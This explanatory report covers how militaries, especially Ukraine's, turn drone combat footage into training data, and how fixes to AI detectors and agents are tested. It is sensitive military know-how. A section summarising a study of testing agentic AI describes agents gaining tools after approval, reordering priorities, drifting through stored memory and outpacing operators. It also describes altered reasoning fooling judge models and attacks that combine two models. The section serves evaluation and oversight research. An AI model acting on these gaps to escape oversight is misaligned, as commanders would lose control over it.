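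Even a fix that the government owns may never reach units other than the one that asked for it. An April 2025 GAO audit of the Pentagon's effort to connect its command systems, cited by CSIS, found duplicated work and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". Probasco recommends a shared library of vetted applications, so that a detector repaired for one corps would be available to others with the same need. Each entry would have to list the conditions in which the repair worked, because a detector corrected for rain may still fail in snow.

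## How combat recordings become training data in Ukraine

Ukraine has probably gone further than anywhere else in labelling combat recordings and using them to train the next version of a model. Developers there have reason to hurry, because innovation cycles at the front last months or sometimes weeks, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

### From the drone's camera to a new model

In an invented example, a reconnaissance drone films a Russian tank parked beside a line of trees, with a metal cage welded over its turret. The drone's crew share the video through DELTA, the battle-management system that gives Ukrainian forces a common digital map. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that DELTA carried more than 75,000 video streams a day in mid-2026.

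The video is of little use until someone ties it to a place, a time and a task. According to NextGenDefense, crews enter the launch type, route, task and drone details in a DELTA module called Mission Control. Troops also mark what they find on the map, adding more than 8 million objects a month. Mission Control replaced two paper forms in early 2026. Six months after its launch, it was handling 50,000 missions and troops were submitting more than 230,000 reports a week, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Mission Control data*. With the video, the map and the mission records in one system, an analyst should be able to find recordings of caged tanks near a particular town in May.

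Next, a labeller draws a box round the tank and names it, perhaps after software has suggested an answer. By August 2026 the ministry had 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, mostly from DELTA, according to its *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. That many frames would make 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second, though labellers presumably pick frames that differ from one another, so the set covers far more of the war than that. Still, most of what the drones film is never labelled. A developer with the call sign Walrus, who builds AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, says in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that this is because labelling and cleaning the data are among the slowest and most expensive parts of the work. In his experience, they also matter far more than the quality of the model.

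The labelled frames go into one of Ukraine's two controlled environments. Avengers Labs, run by the team that built DELTA, holds the 5 million frames. The Brave1 Dataroom, named after the state's defence-technology cluster, opened in January 2026. It runs on Palantir's software and began with visual and thermal recordings of aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia uses against Ukraine, according to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* reports that more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using Avengers Labs in September. By late November, more than 130 companies were using the Dataroom and had developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets. The ministry now plans to merge the two environments, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers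 Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*.

Finally, units use the models at the front. Avengers, the detector inside DELTA, marks enemy equipment in live video. Other models steer a drone through the last part of its attack after an operator has picked the target, or search an assigned area for targets themselves. Each flight produces new recordings, some of which show the model's mistakes. If the current detector misses the caged tank and a labeller adds the box by hand, the next version can be trained on that example.

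Avengers may process only a small share of the streams that DELTA carries. The ministry says Avengers processes more than 100,000 streams a month, while DELTA carries 75,000 a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both figures, Avengers would process less than 5 per cent of them.

### How much footage there is

The figure journalists often quote, 2 million hours (228 years) of video, comes from Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024). It refers to OCHI, a separate non-profit system that gathers feeds from more than 15,000 drone crews. OCHI's founder said 5 to 6 terabytes arrived each day, according to dev.ua.

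*Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) gives almost the same two figures for the government's portal for allies. The portal may have absorbed OCHI's archive, but more likely the old OCHI figures are being repeated for a new system. At the 8 megabits a second assumed earlier, 5 terabytes a day is about 1,400 hours of video, so OCHI alone should have added roughly 750,000 hours in the 18 months between the two reports. The ministry counts frames and streams rather than hours, so there is no reliable current total.

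### How allies train without taking the data

In March 2026 the Ukrainian cabinet adopted Resolution 310, which lets approved Ukrainian and foreign companies train models on battlefield data. The Ministry of Defence promises training "without direct access to sensitive databases" in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April and signed one with Britain on 24 August. Britain was the first foreign country to get access to Avengers Labs itself, and Denmark had joined by November.

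In Ukraine, a company brings its model to the data instead of copying the dataset to its own computers, as it normally would. Officials first check that the company is not under sanctions and that its owners and managers have no ties to Russia. Its engineers then train and test the model inside a secure perimeter, from which they can't download the frames. They presumably leave with the trained weights and test scores, since the exercise would otherwise be of little use to them. The ministry also anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering people who are still fighting, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026).

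In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Ukraine's Avengers battlefield dataset. It is especially interested in drones that still work when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. Proposals have to serve both Britain and Ukraine, according to Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine Avengers Battlefield Dataset to Twelve Firms* (2026).

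The delay means that partners always train on data from a slightly earlier stage of the war. The restrictions also prevent an engineer in Bristol who wants to know why a model misses caged tanks from taking 200 examples home to study with colleagues. Some risk of a leak remains, although Компьютерное Обозрение suggests otherwise. Attackers have recovered fragments of training data from some kinds of models, but a detector that returns only boxes gives them little information to use.

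### What crews tell manufacturers

Crews also send feedback in words. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, units can buy from more than 1,600 products on Brave1 Market, an online marketplace, at the ministry's expense and leave reviews. They can also contact manufacturers directly to order the changes they need. Foreign developers can get comments from frontline users through the Test in Ukraine programme. For decisions above unit level, the ministry lists procurement in *Over 150,000 digital reports* as one use of Mission Control's data.

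A review can explain what video doesn't show, such as why a crew switched off automatic guidance that kept following shadows. The marketplace also gives the manufacturer a reason to listen, because the unit can spend its next budget on a rival's drone. But a review may not identify the cause of a problem. "Loses the target" could describe a weak detector, a jammed radio link or a dirty lens, and a manufacturer that guesses wrong may retrain a model that was working properly.

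### Points for filmed hits

Part of that budget comes from a reward scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints. Units earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or seriously wound and each piece of equipment they hit, and they exchange the points for drones and other equipment. A claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), and analysts in Kyiv check the footage. When the BBC reported on the scheme, a destroyed tank was worth 40 points and a damaged one 20, but the values are now classified.

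The scheme helps anyone building a dataset, because armies often struggle to get tired crews to file evidence. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind it, told the BBC that 90 to 95 per cent of fighting units took part. The second video often comes from a surveillance drone, which gives labellers another view of the target after the strike.

However, the scheme mainly pays for successes. A crew whose drone dived at a tractor earns nothing by sending in the video, although it would probably be more useful for training a detector than another video of a burning tank. Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025), by two US Army lawyers, argues that filming every claimed hit can encourage crews to obey the laws of war. It also notes that units may not have to submit all their footage, so they could leave out questionable strikes. Mission Control should narrow this gap, because it records missions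 whether or not they end in a claim.

Changes in the points also change the data. Fedorov said that raising the reward for killing an infantryman from two points to six doubled the number killed in a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills*. Suppose 200 of 1,000 hit videos in one month show infantry and the rest show vehicles. If only the infantry hits double, infantry rise from 20 to 33 per cent of the videos, even if the Russian force at the front stays the same. A developer could mistake that rise for a change in enemy tactics. The effects of rewards and tactics are hard to separate because officials also raise rewards in response to real changes in tactics.

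Some soldiers dislike the incentives. One complained to the BBC that units spend too much time claiming each other's hits and deliberately attack vehicles that are already disabled. Each of these attacks adds footage of a disabled vehicle that the crew has a reason to describe as working. The analysts in Kyiv separate "hit" from "destroyed", which could help labellers if that distinction is kept with the video.

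Officials can also use points to fill gaps in the record. According to the ministry's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*, they now also award points for supply runs by ground robots and for reconnaissance more than 20 kilometres beyond the front line, with extra points if a later strike confirms the target. Rewarding useful videos of failures in the same way would cost little, but crews might stage some failures to earn points.

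### What the footage leaves out

Drones that the enemy jams or shoots down often leave little or no video. Crews lose more drones where jamming is heavy and air defences are strong, and in those places smoke, interference and careful camouflage also make detection harder. The surviving footage therefore underrepresents these difficult conditions, a problem statisticians call selection bias.

Suppose 40 per cent of sorties return video, and the detector correctly identified 90 per cent of the targets on those sorties but only 50 per cent on the rest. If each sortie met the same number of targets, the detector's overall accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, or 66 per cent. An analyst who has only the returned video will overestimate it at 90 per cent.

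Nobody knows how often the detector was right on the lost sorties. From the returned video alone, its true overall rate could be anything from 36 per cent, if it was always wrong on those sorties, to 96 per cent, if it was always right.

The bias also distorts comparisons over time.

| Situation | Sorties that return video | Rate on returned video | Rate on lost sorties | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
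| At the start | 40% | 90% | 50% | 66% |
| After retraining on returned video | 40% | 95% | 50% | 68% |
| After heavier jamming, without retraining | 20% | 90% | 50% | 58% |

Retraining appears to add five percentage points but actually adds two. Heavier jamming causes a loss of eight points, but the analyst's figure doesn't change. Comparing the short decision records that a drone can send by radio with the view from a second drone would partly fix this. Checking even 100 lost sorties this way, with one target each, would narrow the range from 36–96 per cent to about 60–72 per cent, if those sorties were typical of the rest.

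False labels can also make the worse of two models score higher on a test. Suppose a test set contains 100 objects labelled "tank", ten of which are inflatables that fooled the labellers. A detector that identifies the 90 real tanks and rejects the inflatables will score 90, while one that labels all 100 as tanks will score 100, so a developer who trusts the test will send the worse model to the front.

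Camouflage skews the dataset, which can contain only the hidden guns that somebody found. The best-hidden ones are missing from both the training and test images. One of the analysts in Kyiv told the BBC that artillery was the hardest part of the job because the Russians are so good at hiding and digging.

Even correctly labelled footage becomes outdated as the enemy adapts. CEPA notes that Russian crews add cages, improvised armour and camouflage structures, so a model trained on older pictures may not recognise a tank. Russia has also moved much of its equipment away from the front and relies more on small groups of infantry, some on motorbikes. A large archive of armoured columns from the first years of the war still doesn't train a detector to recognise two men on a motorbike. Developers can give recent footage more weight, but then they have fewer examples of everything else.

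Developers also need different footage for different tasks. Jack, another National Guard developer, told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed at long range is a different problem from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that thermal tracking at night differs from tracking in daylight. A company can therefore have access to 5 million frames and still lack the few thousand it needs for a particular task.

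### Whether the models have improved

The best-known performance figure, 70 per cent, has been reported with two meanings. In October 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reported that the AI in DELTA detected equipment in an average of 2.2 seconds with 70 per cent accuracy "for unique units". In August 2026, the ministry stated that the system detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. Because the first figure could measure precision rather than the share of targets detected, comparing the two doesn't show whether the system improved in those ten months.

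The second claim also depends on someone having counted the targets the AI missed. If people counted them by watching the same video, the count leaves out any targets that both they and the AI missed. Suppose the people found 100 targets, the AI found 70 of those, and another 40 were too well hidden for either to find. The AI would then have found 70 of 140 targets, or half.

Other official claims are even harder to test. The Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* states that real-world data significantly improves recognition accuracy, but gives no before-and-after figures. It also describes technology that can automate 95 per cent of the drone interception process, a figure that refers to the degree of automation, not the share of drones hit. According to RBC-Ukraine, three developments tested in Avengers Labs are now being used successfully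 in battle, but the report doesn't name them or give results.

In DELTA's more detailed counts, confirmed drone strikes rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. Better software may have contributed, but so could more drones, more thorough reporting or higher rewards. The total also includes enemy drones shot down. A dataset of sorties with and without AI guidance, in similar weather and against similar targets, would give much better evidence of the guidance's effect, and Mission Control may already hold the necessary records.

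The government also does the checking. UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260,000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026) reports that a fund under the digital ministry verifies the drone kills recorded in DELTA, and that nobody has confirmed the totals independently. Video evidence makes the totals more credible than ordinary wartime estimates, but they count what the whole force hit and don't isolate a new model's contribution.

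The five million labelled frames very likely helped, since a model trained only on peacetime pictures would have had no examples of caged tanks. People outside Ukraine do not know how much the frames helped. Ukraine could give them a much better idea by publishing results from a regression test, which reruns a stored set of past cases on every new version of the software, but it has good reason not to tell Russia which targets its software misses.

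### How findings reach NATO

NATO and Ukraine opened the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) in Bydgoszcz on 17 February 2025. It reports to Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters responsible for changing how the alliance fights. Its staff analyse military and civilian experience from the war and apply the lessons to doctrine, training and planning. In 2026, for example, it ran seminars in Lublin where Polish and German officers studied how drones, electronic warfare and intelligence had changed tactical operations.

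The report route is slower. In September 2024, NATO's older lessons centre in Lisbon published a collection of findings on the war from analyses that ended that March. Six months is quick for doctrine, but a Ukrainian drone manufacturer might change its product several times in that period. The delay matters less for lasting lessons, such as how to organise a drone unit, than for details that change quickly, such as what this year's tanks look like.

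Ukraine and NATO work together on technology through separate channels. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that Ukraine has taken DELTA to a NATO exercise that tests whether allies' systems can exchange data. In November 2025, NATO and Ukraine launched a joint programme to expand the use of technology that already has tested prototypes, according to the alliance's communications agency (NCIA, 2025).

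Ukraine shares the training data through agreements with individual allied governments. A British detector could therefore be trained to recognise tanks fitted with cages before NATO doctrine covers them, while an ally without an agreement would receive the doctrine but not the training images.

### Other theatres and the people in the pictures

An American company, Enabled Intelligence, offers more than 500,000 hours of labelled Ukrainian drone footage to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026) quotes the company's founder as saying that the footage covers "every weather condition, every terrain type". The war has not been fought in desert or jungle, so this can't be literally true, and the targets are mostly Russian or Soviet designs. The footage should be very useful for defending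 Poland or the Baltic states, where the land and the likely enemy are similar, but less useful in the Pacific, where a detector might need to find small boats among islands.

Lessons about Ukraine's process may transfer to other forces better than its model weights do. Another force could copy how Ukraine links video to mission records, then collect pictures of its own terrain.

The proportion of civilians also changes when a system is used away from the front. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a pilot that uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors. The sensors will first protect a British defence site from protestors and people gathering intelligence, and could later guard airports and prisons. If a system flagged 95 per cent of hostile people and 5 per cent of harmless ones,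 more than 99 per cent of its flags would be right near the front, where perhaps 90 of every 100 people are enemy soldiers. Outside a British base, where perhaps one passer-by in 1,000 is hostile, about one in 50 of the same system's flags would be right.

That pilot also raises a problem of consent, since footage of people recorded in a war could help train systems that watch protesters in another country. Nobody asked the soldiers and civilians in the footage for permission, and in many cases it would have been impossible to ask. The Washington Post describes a video, submitted for points, in which a drone zooms in on a dead soldier's face. Ukraine has a strong case for using such footage to defend itself, but a weaker one for sharing it for unrelated purposes.

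Anonymising the data helps, but it is unclear whether this means blurring faces or only removing unit names and coordinates. A detector can recognise infantry even if their faces are blurred. Location is harder to hide, because anyone who knows a village may recognise its church and crossroads. A long delay also protects the village's residents less than it protects a unit that has moved on.

Enabled Intelligence, which sells combat footage, doesn't disclose who supplies its recordings, so a buyer can't easily check whether the crews, their commanders or the Ukrainian state agreed to the sale. Public releases about the official Dataroom also don't specify data rights or commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*. If Ukraine later withdraws a recording, deleting the file will not remove its influence from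 models already trained on it. Developers would have to retrain those models without the recording, which they could do only if their provenance records showed which models had used it.

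## Checking that a fix has worked

A lesson identified becomes a lesson learned when someone has shown, with separate evidence for each point, that the fix is in place, that the old failure no longer occurs, and that no new failure has replaced it.

Suppose the supplier delivers the retrained tank detector in March. In June, nine of the brigade's 60 drones still run the old version because they were away for repair. If they fly as often as the others, 15 per cent of flights still use the faulty version. The version number in each decision record would show this. Changes in procedure need the same check. The order to look at every stationary tank on the thermal camera counts as implemented only if the logs show that someone is opening the thermal picture.

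A month without complaints may mean that the detector now recognises wrecks, but it may also mean that the brigade has moved somewhere with no wrecks, or that the gunners have given up reporting errors. To tell whether the fix has worked, testers need to know how many wrecks came into the detector's view and how many of those it got wrong.

New failures are easy to miss because people tend to test what they set out to repair. The first retrained detector would have passed a test on wrecks alone, but it missed four of the 18 working tanks. An overall score can also hide new failures. Suppose a test has 950 tanks in the open and 50 under camouflage nets. After an update, the detector misses 57 of the tanks in the open instead of 95, and 20 of those under nets instead of 5. Total misses fall from 100 to 77, but the detector now misses 40 per cent of the camouflaged tanks.

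### Tests built from past failures

Engineers can add the original frames of the burnt-out tanks to the regression test, the set of stored cases they rerun on every new version. They label the frames from ground truth and write down what counts as a pass. They also add frames the old version handled correctly, such as working tanks in the same light, so that the test catches an update that stops reporting tanks altogether.

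Checking a fix to a language model requires repeated runs. If the model still drops the date from 20 per cent of its patrol report summaries, a single run has an 80 per cent chance of missing the fault. Ten runs would expose it about 89 per cent of the time.

A model can pass all these tests and be no better on new cases, most simply because the stored frames were in its training data. Suppose the library holds 200 frames of the same 12 hulks, and engineers train the next version on all of them. It may learn those hulks and score 200 out of 200, but still mistake 40 of 100 wrecks on another range for working tanks. The brigade's own check may have this weakness. If the second retraining used pictures of the four missed tanks, finding them again on the same range would be little evidence that the model can find others.

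A test can overstate a model's accuracy even when its images are kept out of the training data. Suppose engineers train 20 versions that are each correct 90 per cent of the time, then choose the one that scores best on 100 test images. That version will probably score about 95 by luck alone. A programme office can guard against this with two test sets: an open one that engineers use every day, and a sealed one, from different places and dates, that somebody else runs only on the version the engineers intend to release. The office has to add new cases to the sealed set regularly, since engineers learn a little about its contents from each reported score.

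### How many clean trials are enough

If a system fails at a true rate *p* and trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, because a system with any higher rate would probably have failed at least once. For small rates, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

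To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If they allow one failure, they need about 4,700 trials, and if they allow two, they need about 6,300. They should set the number of trials beforehand, because a tester who keeps going until the results look good will sometimes pass a bad system.

The trials also have to be independent. A drone camera that films one wreck at 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but those frames are much closer to one trial than to 3,000. The result holds only for conditions like those in the test, so separate assurances for day, night and snow would take about 9,000 trials.

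Small samples can still show large changes. The original detector mistook 11 of 12 hulks for working tanks, and the final version mistook two of 12. If the two versions were equally prone to the mistake, a fall that large would happen by chance about once in 3,000 times. The brigade therefore has good grounds for saying that it removed most of the false alarms. The evidence about missed tanks is much weaker, because finding all 18 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 15 per cent, so the brigade can't be confident that the fix didn't make the detector miss more tanks.

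Rare failures are harder to compare. Suppose a language model makes six serious errors in 2,000 summaries before a change and two in 1,000 afterwards. The observed rate has fallen by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. But if the change did nothing, each of the eight errors had a one-in-three chance of falling in the later group, which has a third of the summaries. Two or fewer would fall there about 47 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 39,000 summaries from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

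Testing the old and new versions on the same new cases reduces the number of cases needed. Suppose the old version fails on six of 2,000 cases, and the new one gets all six right without failing on any others. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of a result this strongly in favor of the new one would be 1 in 64. If the new version instead corrects five errors and introduces three, there is too little evidence to tell whether it is better.

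### When the model changes first

A brigade that processes 40 targets a day would need 75 days to collect 3,000 trials. If a new model arrives after 30 days, the brigade will have only 1,200. Even with no failures in those trials, it could conclude only that the old model fails less than about once in 400 cases, and it would have almost no direct evidence about the new one.

When a new model replaces the old one, staff can test it on the stored cases the same afternoon, and any improvements to the screen or crew training remain in place. But the count of clean trials starts again. Staff can shorten the wait by running the new model silently beside the old one, on the same live inputs, and examining the cases where the two disagree. They would still have to check some of the cases where the models agree, since both can make the same mistake.

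US policy now favours replacing models quickly. The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, issued on 9 January 2026, calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers, and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. Officials are to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions, but the strategy sets no measure for how often a known fault comes back.

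The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, also calls for rapid adoption, but "assurance" is one of its four pillars. It requires testing, and it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters for lessons because an unannounced update would make earlier test results unreliable. The Secretary of War, through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. Some of these methods may be classified and never made public.

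### The case for speed and the case against

Test reports rarely count the errors that occur while a brigade waits for a better model. Suppose the old model makes ten serious errors in every 1,000 targets and its replacement makes five. Holding the replacement back for 75 days, or 3,000 targets, causes 15 avoidable errors. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth argues similarly in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, saying the department now treats obstacles such as testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The Department of War's strategy goes further and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's secure cloud. A model that old may have faults that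 its supplier has since corrected.

The argument is weak because nobody knows the replacement makes five errors until somebody has tested it. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, objects that the board turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May it increased the number of authorised suppliers of frontier models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. They add that operators who don't know how a model fails learn to distrust it and work around it, in which case deploying it quickly has gained nothing.

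Some of their criticism of the June memorandum goes too far. They write that it mandates new models within a month, but that deadline comes from the January strategy and is not in the memorandum's public text. They also write that it names no office responsible for assurance. It does say who must write the test methods, but not who must test each new model, and it directs no money to the work.

Thirty days is enough time to run 3,000 stored cases many times if somebody has already collected and labelled them, but not enough to collect them from scratch. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether that work is done before the new model appears, and on what the model is for. An error in a draft leave policy is easy to correct, so a unit can reasonably find such errors during use. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that summarises evidence about civilians near a target.

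### Fewer people to check

The same department has cut the office that oversees operational tests, which show whether a weapon works in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and estimated the changes would save $300 million a year.

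GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126, of which 106 were filled, possibly because it includes more administrative staff. The recovery has been uneven. The land warfare team went from 19 positions to four and then five, while the cyber team is nearly back to its old size.

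The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had merged or been cancelled. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The staff warned that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They have an interest in saying so, and GAO does not name a weapon that reached troops with a fault because of reduced oversight. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

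Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, said the cuts will prevent it from meeting its obligations to Congress, according to CBS News. Regression tests depend on old data, and GAO reports that the office relies on a repository of test data that a contractor manages. When work on a support contract stopped, access to test data was disrupted for about two months.

The Pentagon also has few people to oversee responsible use of AI. The office it assigned to that job in 2022 had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

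### Agents on a command staff

AI agents are harder to check than a detector because they work over many steps. In June the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence such testing could justify. It draws on 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and on interviews with about a dozen experts. It identifies eight assumptions behind those practices, all of which agents weaken.

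| What testers usually assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes they can sample | Invent new actions as it works |
| They can specify the inputs | Choose which sources to consult |
| The connected systems are known | Gain tools and subagents after approval |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Let a small early difference change every later step |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Behave differently because of what it has stored |
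| The objective is fixed | Reorder its priorities |
| Parts that pass alone are a guide to the whole | Pass loosely worded text to other agents, which misread it |
| An operator can supervise | Work faster than the operator can check |

The fifth assumption matters most for closing a lesson. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group as officers change watch. It stores its own guesses along with real sightings, so the next officer can't tell them apart. After a month its behaviour may differ from what testers saw, but the software version is the same, so nothing prompts a retest. If engineers had earlier fixed a fault that made the agent treat old reports as current, its memory could bring the fault back without a software update.

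The paper suggests keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically giving it a sample of the live inputs. If its outputs differ from the working system's, memory may have changed the working system, but testers first need to know how much two runs of the same version normally differ. The paper also suggests recording everything the agent receives from outside so that engineers can replay a run. A replay shows whether the recorded run is reproducible, but not how the whole system will behave in the field.

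Testers might also use a second model to judge long records of an agent's work. Richard and colleagues advise using such judges to sort cases, not to certify a system. In one experiment they cite, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Testing a system's parts separately is also not enough. In another experiment, attackers got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3 per cent of the time, but 43 per cent of the time when they used the two together.

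The paper recommends making narrower claims. A broad claim that an agent is safe for command work lacks adequate support, but testers may be able to support a claim that it does one defined job under stated conditions, or that a correction reaches every part of the system within the time a mission allows. The paper lists ten such claims. Where evidence is missing, it recommends an expiry date for the approval and a named owner for the remaining risk. A lesson could have both, so that its "learned" status lapses after six months unless somebody repeats the test.

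Most of this argument is based on how agents work, not on trials. The paper covers only public documents, many of the methods it suggests come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in a command post. It also does not specify how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest, which a commander would need to know first. Still, the argument about memory is hard to dismiss, because an agent that learns nothing between watches would lose much of its value.

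The paper also does not assess whether operators can supervise agents, which it calls the largest gap. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What auditors have found

Long before AI, auditors reported that the US military was identifying lessons without following them through. GAO's *Army Training* (1993) found that Army units repeated many mistakes at the combat training centres. The command in charge had no procedure for tracking whether anyone used a lesson or what effect it had, and nobody held the Army's schools accountable for fixing the problems identified. GAO's *Military Training* (1995) found repeated mistakes across the services, some serious enough to risk friendly fire.

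A mistake can recur even after people have acted on the lesson, because soldiers change posts and each rotation at a training centre brings people who never made the earlier mistake. Without tracking, the Army couldn't tell whether soldiers had never been taught a lesson or had been taught it and forgotten, and these problems need different remedies.

Later audits found problems with how the services shared lessons. GAO's *Operational Contract Support* recommended service-wide guidance on collecting lessons about contractors and improvements to the database that the services share. Another audit found that the Marine Corps had recorded lessons from operating the F-35 fighter on its own website, but had no formal way to pass them to the other services. According to HSToday, Marine officials relied on personal relationships, for example by phoning colleagues in the Air Force or Navy.

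These audits are poor evidence of how many lessons are completed in 2026, because they are old and the services have since changed their systems, but they are more useful as a guide to what to look for. An auditor could take 100 AI lessons marked "learned" and compare the software version each test covered with the version now in use. If 70 of the tests covered a version that units no longer run, the services would have to repeat those 70 tests before they could call the lessons learned.
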